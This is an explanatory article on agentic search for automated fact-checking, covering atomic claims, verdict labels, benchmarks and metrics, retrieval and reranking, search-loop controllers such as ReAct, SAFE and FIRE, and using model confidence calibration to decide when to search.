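# Agentic search for factuality checking: how language models decide when to look for evidence, where to look and when to stop

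## Checking a claim against evidence

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to decide whether a written claim is true. Researchers first proposed it as an aid to journalists and content moderators, and the same methods now also check text written by language models. A language model is a program, such as the one behind a chat assistant, that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. It can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Given a claim and a few passages from an encyclopedia or a newspaper, it can also judge whether the passages support the claim.

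A *verifier* is the whole system that takes a claim and returns a label, called its *verdict*. In agentic search, the model inside the verifier also chooses what to look up and whether to look again. Earlier verifiers followed a fixed procedure, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from them.

### Atomic claims and verdicts

A sentence can be partly right, so verifiers split a text into *atomic claims*, each stating a single fact. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 separate facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

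Whether a claim passes a factuality check can depend on which evidence the checker sees, as an example in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) shows. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength but brought heavy rainfall, localized flooding and gusty winds to coastal Texas and Louisiana. The checker split this into four atomic claims, one about the storm's strength and three about its effects. Using only the storm's own Wikipedia page, it passed only the claim about gusty winds. When the researchers added pages from a Wikipedia search, the claims about rainfall and flooding passed too. The claim about hurricane strength passed only after they added pages that link to the storm's page.

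That checker had only two labels, and "not supported" could mean either that the pages contradicted the claim or that they did not address it. Label sets vary between research groups, but *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces them to four. *Supported* and *refuted* mean that the evidence justifies accepting or rejecting the claim. *Conflicting evidence* means that some credible, directly relevant sources support the claim, others contradict it, and nothing resolves the conflict. *Not enough information* means that the evidence justifies none of the other three labels. This last verdict is an abstention and does not imply that the claim is false.

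Evidence sometimes clearly refutes a claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, along with three pieces of evidence that put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. The evidence is less decisive for the claim that Shakira is Canadian, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) pair in *FEVER* with a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. They advised their annotators not to mark this claim as refuted, because a person can hold two citizenships. Without more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship, the right verdict is "not enough information".

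Whether the evidence is enough to support a claim depends on how strictly it is read. The 2026 experiment that used the Kenya claim compared two *judges*, the model calls that read a claim and the selected evidence and give a verdict. The larger judge answered "not enough information" on 59 of 105 claims that annotators had marked supported. In one of these cases, it required evidence linking particular names to an event, while the annotators and a smaller model had accepted the identification as good enough. A verifier that can search can stop when the evidence refutes a claim, but a lack of information may only mean that it has not found the right page yet.

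### Benchmarks and measures

Researchers test verifiers on benchmarks, which are collections of claims that people have already labelled with verdicts. Thorne and colleagues built FEVER from 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by altering Wikipedia sentences and then labelled supported, refuted or not enough information. The evidence comes from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, and about one claim in six needs more than one sentence of evidence. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with evidence from the web written as questions and answers. It uses all four verdicts, and its label for conflicting evidence also covers cherry-picking, where a claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out context. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a set of 1,409 expert-written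 scientific claims to check against 5,183 abstracts. Each claim must be atomic, so a statement that virus droplets travel six feet and stay in the air for three hours has to be split into two.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of claims that receive the right verdict. Accuracy can make a poor verifier look good. In AVeriTeC's test set, 62% of the claims are refuted, because journalists tend to investigate doubtful claims, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 62%.

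Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims, of which 80 are supported and 20 are not:

| | Verifier answers "supported" | Verifier answers "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 supported claims | 76 | 4 |
| 20 unsupported claims | 12 | 8 |

Accuracy is 84%, since 76 + 8 verdicts are right. Each label also has a *precision* (of the claims given the label, the share that should have it) and a *recall* (of the claims that should have the label, the share that were given it). F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.90 for "supported" and 0.50 for "unsupported". *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of these F1 scores, 0.70, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

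The *false support rate* is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier labels supported. Here it is 12 of 20, or 60%, which the verifier's 84% accuracy does not reveal. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat false support as the more serious error for a verifier because it lets unsupported text pass as fact.

### What a model can answer without looking

A verifier could skip the evidence and ask a model whether the claim is true. The model relies on its *internal knowledge*, meaning what it can state from training without looking anything up. This takes little compute and is often accurate for well-known facts, but it is much less accurate on claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 53.2% accuracy on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims without evidence. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored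 61%. InFact, which combines the same model with a stored collection of web articles, reached 72.4%.

Language models' claims about obscure subjects are less often supported by evidence. Min and colleagues found that the supported share of ChatGPT's biographical facts fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Braslavski and colleagues ran a similar test on rivers, natural disasters and car models. Depending on the category, 74% to 88% of GPT-5's facts about popular subjects were supported, compared with 50% to 63% for rare ones. Some of this gap may come from the checking, since Wikipedia pages on obscure subjects contain less information. When the researchers added search results to the evidence, the gap shrank by almost half in each category, though mainly because the scores for popular subjects fell.

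Recent events are a harder limit, because a model's training data stop at some date. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) gives an example from July 31, 2025, when Myanmar's military government ended a four-year state of emergency and announced a December election. The event was new to six of the models in that work. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training. Without search, one model answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly, which gives a rough idea of how often inference alone is enough.

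Language models can misjudge where their knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions on dated US economic facts. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance on events after mid-2021 but kept choosing "I know this value" for events up to early 2023, seven quarters too long. GPT-5 underestimated its knowledge. It picked the right value for 76% of the facts that counted towards the knowledge score but claimed to know only 38% of the full set, and it was right on 61% of those it claimed not to know. A verifier that relied on these claims to decide when to search would therefore search too little with Llama and too much with GPT-5.

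Models also make errors with high confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute these errors to training and evaluation that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, like an exam that gives no points for a blank answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which a model had given a probability of at least 0.95. For common facts, the right answer usually ranked not far below the wrong one. In the small model Mistral-7B, its median rank among the possible next pieces of text was 6, compared with 42 for rare facts. Asking such a model to think again might correct some errors about common facts, but for many rare facts the verifier has to find the answer in an outside source.

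### Finding the passages

The retrieval step fetches text from outside the model. It takes a query, which may be the claim itself, and returns passages ranked by estimated relevance.

The older search method matches words. BM25, the standard formula, scores a passage by the query words it contains, gives more weight to unusual words, and adjusts for length because longer passages contain more words. It works well for names and numbers but misses passages that make the same point in other words. Searching by *embeddings* addresses this. A model turns the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the system ranks passages by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the query's. But this method is weak on rare names. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) recounts that embedding search does drastically worse than BM25 on simple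 questions about particular entities, and copes mainly with entities that were common in its training. It is therefore more likely to miss obscure subjects, which are the ones on which a model most needs outside help.

Hybrid search runs both a keyword search and an embedding search, then merges the results. One common method, reciprocal-rank fusion, ignores the raw scores and adds up 1/(60 + rank) for each passage across the two lists. A passage ranked first by keywords and thirtieth by embeddings gets 1/61 + 1/90, about 0.0275. A passage ranked fifth in both lists gets 2/65, about 0.0308, so it ranks higher in the merged list.

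How much hybrid retrieval helps depends on how hard the search is. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) instead used a weighted sum of BM25 and embedding scores. They tested it on 166 SciFact claims, where the task was to find the right sentence within one known abstract. BM25 ranked a correct sentence first for 81 claims, embeddings for 92 and the best hybrid for 93. They ranked one in the top five for 154, 155 and 156 claims respectively. These differences are tiny, and the team chose the hybrid's weights on the same 166 claims. Each method also had only one abstract to search and so could miss little, and the result does not carry over to searching millions of pages.

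*Reranking* then scores each shortlisted passage again, using a model that reads the claim and passage together. This is slower than comparing lists of numbers, so it suits dozens of candidates rather than a whole collection. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier in which each search returns at most 40 candidates and at most eight passages, called the *evidence packet*, go on to the judge.

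Pavlíček and colleagues also use an invented claim, "the founder of Acme was born in France", to show a problem that ranking cannot fix. To confirm the claim, a verifier needs three passages, which say that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a single query may well miss it, and the verifier has no reason to search for Alder before reading the second passage.

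### The fixed pipeline and its gaps

FActScore, from 2023, set the pattern that later systems modified. It measures the share of atomic facts in a text that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues applied it to biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. They first used human checkers, at about $4 per biography, and then built an automated version. In the automated version, one model splits the text into atomic facts, a retriever fetches a set number of Wikipedia passages for each fact, and a judge uses the passages to label the fact true or false.

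The experiment also showed that automated estimates can be far too high without the middle step. Human checkers found that 42.5% of the facts in biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, were supported. With ChatGPT as the judge, the automated estimate was 82.1% without passages to read and 47.6% with them. The best automated variants came within two percentage points of the human totals, although wrong verdicts on individual facts can cancel out and still produce a close total.

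Wikipedia gave FActScore a narrow base of evidence. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not mention this, and FActScore marked the fact unsupported, even though the film's Wikipedia page confirms it.

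SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced the encyclopedia with Google. *HalluLens* (2025) describes SAFE as based on two ideas, checking individual facts and using a live search engine instead of a fixed reference. SAFE first rewrites each atomic claim so that it makes sense alone ("the film" becomes the film's title) and drops claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a query and searches, five times by default, then judges the claim against the results.

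On 786 facts, Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, against 70% for FActScore. The annotators could search the whole web, which put FActScore at a disadvantage because it was confined to Wikipedia. SAFE was also slow and expensive, at about 28 minutes and $0.49 per answer. The team then built a cheaper checker that looked at a Wikipedia page first and sent one query to Google only if the page did not support the fact. This checker agreed with the annotators 89% of the time. SAFE's five searches per fact had often returned duplicates, and the team suspected that the extra text distracted the model judging the fact.

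Zheng and colleagues later reran both older systems. FActScore averaged 36 searches per answer and SAFE 107, partly because both check each claim separately and look up the same people and events repeatedly. On one benchmark of long answers, SAFE had a macro-F1 of 63.4% and a false support rate of 64%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, without search, had a macro-F1 of 65.1% and a false support rate of 69%. Many searches therefore do not guarantee a better verdict, but the comparison does not show that search is useless, because differences in the underlying models may explain part of the result.

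In this recipe, the designer makes several decisions before seeing any claim. One is whether to search at all. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) criticizes SAFE for running a preset number of searches however simple the claim, even when the model could have settled it from internal knowledge. Another is where to look: FActScore always uses Wikipedia and SAFE always uses Google, whether the claim concerns a film director or a drug trial. The designer also decides when to stop. Five searches are too many for a claim about the capital of France but may be too few for one about the founder of Acme, and the pipeline never checks for *sufficiency*, the state in which the evidence justifies a definite verdict. If the model makes these decisions instead, the pipeline becomes a *search loop*, in which the model reasons, searches, reads the result and chooses its next step.

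## The loop of thinking, searching and observing

A search loop runs in turns. At each turn the model receives the claim, its own earlier steps and their results. It writes some reasoning and then chooses to run a search, open a page, or stop with a verdict. If it chooses to search or open a page, the surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn.

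Wang and colleagues give this a notation. Let *c* be the claim together with a cutoff date, usually the day the claim appeared, after which evidence does not count. At turn *t* the model produces reasoning *r*ₜ and an action *a*ₜ, and the program returns an observation *o*ₜ, such as a list of search results. The history that the model sees at turn *t* is then

*h*ₜ = (*c*, *r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

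A budget *M* caps the number of searches and page visits. Wang and colleagues set it at 30. In pseudocode:

```
history = [claim, cutoff date]
calls = 0
while calls < M:
    reasoning, action = model(history)
    if action is a verdict:
        return verdict
    observation = run(action)      # search(query) or open(page)
    add reasoning, action, observation to history
    calls = calls + 1
return final_verdict(history)      # budget spent
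```

The last line follows FIRE, in which Xie and colleagues make the model judge from the evidence it has collected once it reaches the limit. FIRE's loop is a simpler version of this one in which the model cannot open pages. At each turn, the model either gives its final answer, if it is confident, or writes the next query. It can answer even at the first turn, when it has no evidence, so a confident model can settle an easy claim without searching.

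### Where the pattern comes from

The loop of reasoning, action and observation comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At the time, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. A model could reason step by step without looking anything up, or act without writing down why. ReAct treats a written thought as another kind of action. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it stays in the history, where later steps can build on it.

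For fact-checking, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, three worked examples and a deliberately crude interface to Wikipedia. The model could search for a title and get the first five sentences of the page, look up a word within that page, or finish. Accuracy on FEVER claims was 56.3% with reasoning alone, 58.9% with actions alone and 60.9% with both. These gains were small, and systems trained specifically for FEVER reached 89.5%. The best prompted result was 64.6%, achieved by having the model first answer several times from internal knowledge and start the loop of reasoning and searching only if no answer made up at least half of its responses.

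The loop changed the kinds of errors the model made more than it changed the score. Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned and for none when it used the loop. Of the loop's failures, 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful, and 47% were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

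Researchers disagree about how much the written thoughts contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text-based game. It attributed the model's performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and found no benefit from interleaving reasoning with actions. This is a good reason not to credit the thoughts with too much, but there is still a simpler reason to search in turns, because some queries contain words the verifier does not know at the start.

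### The founder of Acme

One example, from Pavlíček and colleagues, is the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Its three passages link Acme to Mira, Mira to Alder, and Alder to France.

Suppose the verifier searches a large collection once, with the claim as its query. It will probably find the first passage, which contains the name Acme. The second passage shares only the word "born" with the claim, a word that appears in nearly every biography in the collection. Thousands of passages about other French towns match the claim as well as the third does. Searching by meaning does not solve this, because the claim mentions neither Mira nor Alder. The search is likely to return one useful passage and many about other founders and other French people.

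A successful run of the loop could go like this:

| Turn | Query | Passage found | Word taken from an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | founder of Acme | Mira founded Acme | none |
| 2 | Mira, founder of Acme, birthplace | Mira was born in Alder | Mira |
| 3 | Alder, which country | Alder is a city in France | Alder |
| 4 | none: stop with "supported" | | |

The searches have to come in this order. If the model stops after turn 2, the right verdict is "not enough information". If the last passage had put Alder in Belgium, the same three searches would have ended in "refuted". In turn 2, a query that drops "founder of Acme" could return the wrong person's birthplace, since there may be many people called Mira.

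With a real city such as Lyon, the model might skip turn 3 because it can identify the country as France without a search. Whether that is acceptable depends on the verifier's design, because a judge instructed to rely only on the passages would still lack evidence that Lyon is in France.

Even when the search finds all three passages, the judge may not receive them all. In the loop of Wang and colleagues, the same model searches and gives the verdict, with access to the whole history. Pavlíček and colleagues separate the two jobs. Their judge receives the claim and the eight-passage evidence packet, but in most of their designs it doesn't receive the intermediate conclusions ("the founder is Mira"). Whenever new passages arrive, the program reselects the packet by ranking each passage against the original claim. The sentence about Alder looks nearly irrelevant to that claim, so another passage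 about Acme can take its place. A new passage can also displace a link that was already in the packet.

### Five ways to control the search

The *controller* is the part of a verifier that decides what to search for and whether to search again. Pavlíček and colleagues built five controllers, which differ in what they keep between searches and how much they leave to the model.

| Controller | What it remembers | What the model decides | Limit |
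|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | nothing | nothing about the search | one search |
| Sufficiency gate | the current packet | whether the packet is enough and, if not, what is missing | three searches |
| Question list | its questions and which ones have answers | the questions, their status and the follow-up queries | three searches, then three follow-ups |
| Dependency plan | an ordered plan and the accepted answers | the steps and the answer to each | four steps |
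| Tool agent | the passages it has collected and its findings so far | every action, including how to search and what enters the packet | twelve model calls, with at most six searches |

The *single pass* sends the claim as its only query and gives the results to the judge. On the Acme claim, it finds the right evidence only by luck. But it is simple, and it makes no follow-up queries that could lead the search off topic.

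The *sufficiency gate* starts with the same search, then shows the packet to the model and asks whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, which fact is missing. A program checks the proposed follow-up for length, repetition and embedded instructions before running it. The budget of three searches is just enough for the Acme example if the searches for the claim itself, Mira's birthplace and Alder's country all succeed. If one search fails or the chain has one more link, the budget runs out before the model has all the evidence. The gate also relies on a single judgement, so if the model accepts a packet that mentions Acme, a founder and France without connecting them, the search ends there.

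With the *question list*, which Pavlíček and colleagues call a ledger, the model plans its questions before reading anything. For Acme it might write "Who founded Acme?", "Where was the founder of Acme born?" and "Is that place in France?" It can't use the last question as a query until it has a name for "that place". After the first searches, the model marks which questions the packet answers and writes one follow-up for each open one. It may have found Mira by then, but if the follow-ups go out together, the query about Alder still depends on a result that has not arrived. The list works well for a claim whose parts are independent, such as one about a storm's rainfall, flooding and wind, but poorly for a chain.

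The *dependency plan* handles chains of questions by recording which question needs the answer to another, so "Where was Mira born?" waits until a source has yielded the name Mira. After each search the model proposes an answer and a supporting quotation, and the program uses the answer in the next query only if the quotation occurs in the source. Otherwise, the program may allow a reworded search, but it does not substitute a guess. This controller also keeps the passages of an accepted chain together in the packet and passes the chain to the judge, so passages found later cannot displace the sentence about Mira. The method is fragile because the plan, each answer and each quotation must be in the required format, and a failure in any of them counts as a failure of the whole check. A quotation can also be genuine but refer to a different person named Mira.

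The *tool agent* comes closest to the pseudocode above. At each step the model chooses whether to run a keyword, embedding or hybrid search, read passages it has found more closely, rerank everything collected so far, or finish and nominate the packet. It can read the text around a passage, which could save a search if the next sentence gives Mira's birthplace. The agent must read a passage before using it. Because it chooses its own steps, it can make errors that the simpler designs cannot. It can find the sentence about Alder and then leave it out of the packet, or repeat an action until the program cuts it off.

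Xie and colleagues found that their models often wrote near-identical queries, even when instructed to look for new information. To prevent this, they ended the loop after two successive queries or results that were too similar. This cut the search cost for 631 claims from $0.44 to $0.29, and the F1 scores stayed the same.

Pavlíček and colleagues found that none of the other four controllers was consistently more accurate than the single pass, so a more elaborate controller is not necessarily better.

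### Snippets and full pages

A web search engine returns *snippets*, short extracts that accompany each link. FIRE and SAFE judge claims from these extracts alone. Wang and colleagues give their model two tools. One returns ranked snippets with their addresses. The other opens a chosen page, which a second model summarises according to a stated goal, such as finding out which country Alder is in.

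Snippets are quick to read and often enough to check a birthplace. They are much weaker when the verdict depends on a qualification further down the page, or on something the page does not contain. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-written research report which stated that a 2024 trial called PILLAR had found that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The report cited a real press release, but the release was about other studies and mentioned neither the trial nor the figure, which nobody could establish from a two-line extract.

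Huang and colleagues built their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, for claims of this kind, taken from long research reports. It first reads the whole report to work out what the claim means in context. For breadth, it then writes up to five queries meant to cover different parts of the literature, runs them through Google, and has a cheaper model summarise each document. For depth, it writes follow-up questions about details in particular documents that matter to the claim and that a summary may have left out. It then assesses whether the evidence is sufficient, and either gives a verdict or starts another round. It stops after two rounds and keeps at most 40 sources.

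The team tested it on 621 claims from 15 reports, with GPT-4.1 as the main model in every verifier. Precision and recall here refer to the label "supported":

| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
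| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |

SAFE missed well over half of the supported claims. A single sentence seldom confirms a technical claim word for word, and when the snippets contained no such sentence, the snippet-based checkers tended to answer "unsupported". GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team adapted for checking, passed nearly every supported claim, but a third of the claims it passed were unsupported, because it accepted sources that were merely on the same topic. Letting it search more deeply raised the cost to $0.28 and lowered accuracy slightly, to 68.3%.

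Huang and colleagues attribute DeepFact-Eval's lead to the detailed questions it puts to each document. That is plausible, but the comparison changes several things at once. The older checkers split each sentence into atomic claims, and the team marked the whole sentence as failed if any claim failed, which pushes their verdicts towards "unsupported". The benchmark's labels may also favour DeepFact-Eval. Experts revised them over several rounds after reading verdicts and reasons from other verifiers, and in two of those rounds the verifier was DeepFact-Eval. The revisions were mostly improvements, since the experts' accuracy on hidden test claims with known answers rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Still, some of the agreement between DeepFact-Eval and the benchmark may come from its own influence on the labels. On SciFact, where it had no such influence, it matched 84.6% of the original labels in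 a version of the task without "not enough information".

DeepFact-Eval's mistakes show that a verifier sometimes has to read the sources a paper cites as well as the paper itself. In one case, it checked a sentence stating that some research proposes training dedicated models to score long texts. It read the full text of a paper that attributed this proposal to an earlier work, and accepted the claim without checking the earlier work. An expert rejected the claim because the earlier work had used existing language models as judges and had not trained a dedicated one.

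### Several queries at once

In this literature, depth can also mean the number of rounds in which each search can build on the last, and breadth the number of queries sent together in one round. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, examined both in conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries in parallel, while Claude sent one at a time over more rounds. For prompts that led to a search, the median number of queries ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. Later queries included terms from earlier results, as the Acme chain requires.

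These habits depend on more than the model. When Amani and colleagues used models from the same four companies through their programming interfaces, without the consumer apps, only OpenAI's still sent parallel queries. They think the instructions each product gives its model are the likely cause. Parallel queries save time when a claim has independent parts. In the Acme example, they can cover the founder from several angles, but no query in the first round can contain the word "Alder".

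### A verifier that always searches twice

*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic search as a model determining when, where and how to search. A model that writes its own queries in a program that always runs exactly two does not fit this description, because it determines only how to search. It also does not run a search loop in the sense defined above, because it cannot choose to stop.

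If the model writes both queries at the start, no result can affect any action, and the system is a fixed pipeline with better-worded queries. If it writes the second query after reading the first result, however, it can use the name Mira to find her birthplace, but it then has no searches left to find the last passage it needs for a verdict. On an easy claim, the first search may be enough, and the second is then wasted. SAFE has the same half-adaptive design, in which results shape later queries but the number of searches is fixed, at five instead of two.

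A verifier that can search up to twice differs from one that always searches twice, because the model decides whether to search again. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a small verifier of this kind, modelled on FIRE. It retrieved evidence once, and the model then either gave a verdict or asked for a second round. That choice makes the verifier agentic by the definition used here, but only just. The model asked for a second round on 16 of 63 AVeriTeC claims and 17 of 55 climate claims. Compared with a single retrieval, the number of correct verdicts rose from 24 to 30 on AVeriTeC and fell from 33 to 31 on the climate claims. The samples are small, and the second round fetched eight passages where the single retrieval had fetched three, so the extra text may explain some of the gain. The optional search left most of the problem unsolved on AVeriTeC, where the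 same model got 55 of the 63 claims right when given the annotators' own evidence.

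## Deciding whether a search is needed

A model that decides whether to search before seeing any evidence, as in FIRE, can make two kinds of error. *Over-search* is searching for something the model already knows, such as the capital of France, or has already found. *Under-search* is relying on internal knowledge when the verdict needs a search. An unnecessary search usually wastes a little money and time, while a missing one can lead to a wrong verdict, so a designer should give under-search more weight.

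### A threshold for searching

The argument for searching only when unsure goes like this:

1. A model's confidence in its verdict tracks how often it is right.
2. Searches cost money and time, and the results can add noise.
3. Evidence adds little where the model is already right.
4. So the model should search only when its confidence is below some threshold.

Comparing expected losses gives the threshold. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong verdict, *c* the cost of searching, *e*₀ the chance of an error without a search and *e*₁ the chance of an error after one. Answering from internal knowledge loses *L* × *e*₀ on average, and searching first loses *L* × *e*₁ + *c*. The search is worth running when

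*L*(*e*₀ − *e*₁) > *c*, which is the same as *e*₀ > *e*₁ + *c*/*L*.

Suppose an error is 100 times as bad as having to do a search, and the verifier still gets 5% of claims wrong after searching. Then a search is worthwhile when *e*₀, the probability of error without searching, is above 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. If the model's confidence is accurate, *e*₀ is one minus that confidence, so the model should search whenever it is less than 94% confident.

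The fee for a search hardly affects the threshold. Xie and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per search in FIRE. If a wrong verdict does a dollar's worth of damage, *c*/*L* is 0.001, and the threshold depends almost entirely on *e*₁, the error rate after searching. Even a free search is a bad idea if it makes errors more likely. If *e*₁ is 0.05, a model that is right 98% of the time does better without searching, although *e*₁ is probably lower for easy claims than for hard ones.

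Low confidence alone also doesn't justify a search, because the decision depends on the difference between *e*₀ and *e*₁. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked who will be president of the United States in 2075. Its confidence in any name should be very low, but no search can raise it.

The threshold fails if the model's confidence is wrong. Suppose a model reports 97% confidence on claims it gets right only 80% of the time. It skips the search, because 97% is above the threshold, and loses 20 per claim on average. Searching would have lost 6, with 5 from the remaining errors and 1 from the search. Conversely, a model that reports 80% confidence but is right 97% of the time searches and loses 6, when answering directly would have lost 3. With these numbers, overconfidence adds 14 to the average loss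 per claim, and underconfidence adds 3.

### Does confidence track accuracy?

A model is *calibrated* if its reported confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar reported confidence.

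On easy questions, recent models are close to calibrated. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and asked for a confidence with each answer. Both models were right more than 90% of the time, with calibration errors of about 5 and 3 percentage points respectively. They nearly always gave higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones. But each model made fewer than ten errors, so the study provides little evidence about cases where a search would have mattered.

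The confidence a model reports also depends on how one asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded only the request for a confidence score, the scores for 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A verifier with that threshold would have searched for evidence on some claims under one wording and skipped them under another. Asking DeepSeek Flash to assess its answer in a separate step made it much too cautious. Its confidence averaged 78%, although 91% of its answers were right.

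Agreement between a model's repeated answers is another signal of confidence, and the best prompted version of ReAct used it to decide when to search. But a model can repeat the same misconception. In the trivia test, DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer in all three further attempts for four of its nine errors, and Claude did so for two of its eight.

Calibration is worse on claims written for fact-checking. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured a calibration error of 23.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact's scientific claims and 39.4 points for GPT-4o-mini on HoVer, whose claims need several passages of evidence. The errors were mostly due to overconfidence.

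They replaced the reported number with two other signals. One is the gap between the probabilities that the model assigns to "true" and "false" as the next word. For the other, the model writes one explanation assuming the claim is true and another assuming it is false, and a second program measures how far the two contradict each other. If the model has reliably learned that Canberra is Australia's capital, it mentions Canberra in both explanations of the claim that the capital is Sydney. If it hasn't, the explanations are more likely to contradict each other. The verifier answers directly only if the probability gap is large and the explanations are largely consistent.

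This cut the two calibration errors to 12.9 and 20.8 points, a large improvement, but the confidence estimates were still far from accurate. The new signals also improved decisions about searching, with a higher macro-F1 than FIRE on all three datasets in a comparison that kept the same search tool and changed only the trigger. The complete system, which also changes how the model searches, gave only a small gain for GPT-4.1, a stronger model. Its F1 on one benchmark rose from 0.65 to 0.68 for false claims and stayed at 0.76 for true ones. The method also needs access to word probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

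A designer cannot assume that a better model will solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* shows a similar split for factual recall. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon beats it by 54 to 46 on the index that penalises wrong guesses. Models can also be far too confident on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open mathematical conjectures. It predicted that it would resolve 62% of them and resolved 10%. Proving conjectures is very different from recalling facts, but a verifier that handles specialist claims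 should allow for similar overconfidence.

An operator can correct a model's stated confidence by measuring its accuracy on claims like those the verifier will check. If the model is right on 80% of the claims to which it gives 97% confidence, the operator should enter 0.80 in the formula. The operator needs a few hundred reliably labeled claims for this and has to repeat the measurement whenever the model or the prompt changes.

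### FIRE and the price of searching

FIRE, a 2024 preprint published at the NAACL conference in 2025, uses a confidence threshold but does not give it a number. Its prompt tells the model to answer if it can decide "confidently" and to search otherwise. The operator therefore cannot set the threshold at, say, 94%, or raise it for medical claims, where an error does more damage.

Xie and colleagues compared it with SAFE, which always runs five searches, on 559 claims from three benchmarks:

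| Verifier and model | Model calls | Searches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.25 hours |
| FIRE, GPT-4o-mini | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.25 hours |
| SAFE, GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 4.62 hours |
| FIRE, GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 | 1.31 hours |

With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE cost about a third as much as SAFE in model calls and a fifteenth as much in searches. The savings given in the FIRE paper's abstract, 7.6 times for model calls and 16.5 times for searches, are averages over several other systems, some of them more expensive than SAFE. Accuracy was similar overall. The main exception was FacTool-QA, a set of claims from answers to general-knowledge questions, where, with GPT-4o-mini, SAFE had an F1 of 0.67 for false claims and FIRE had 0.59.

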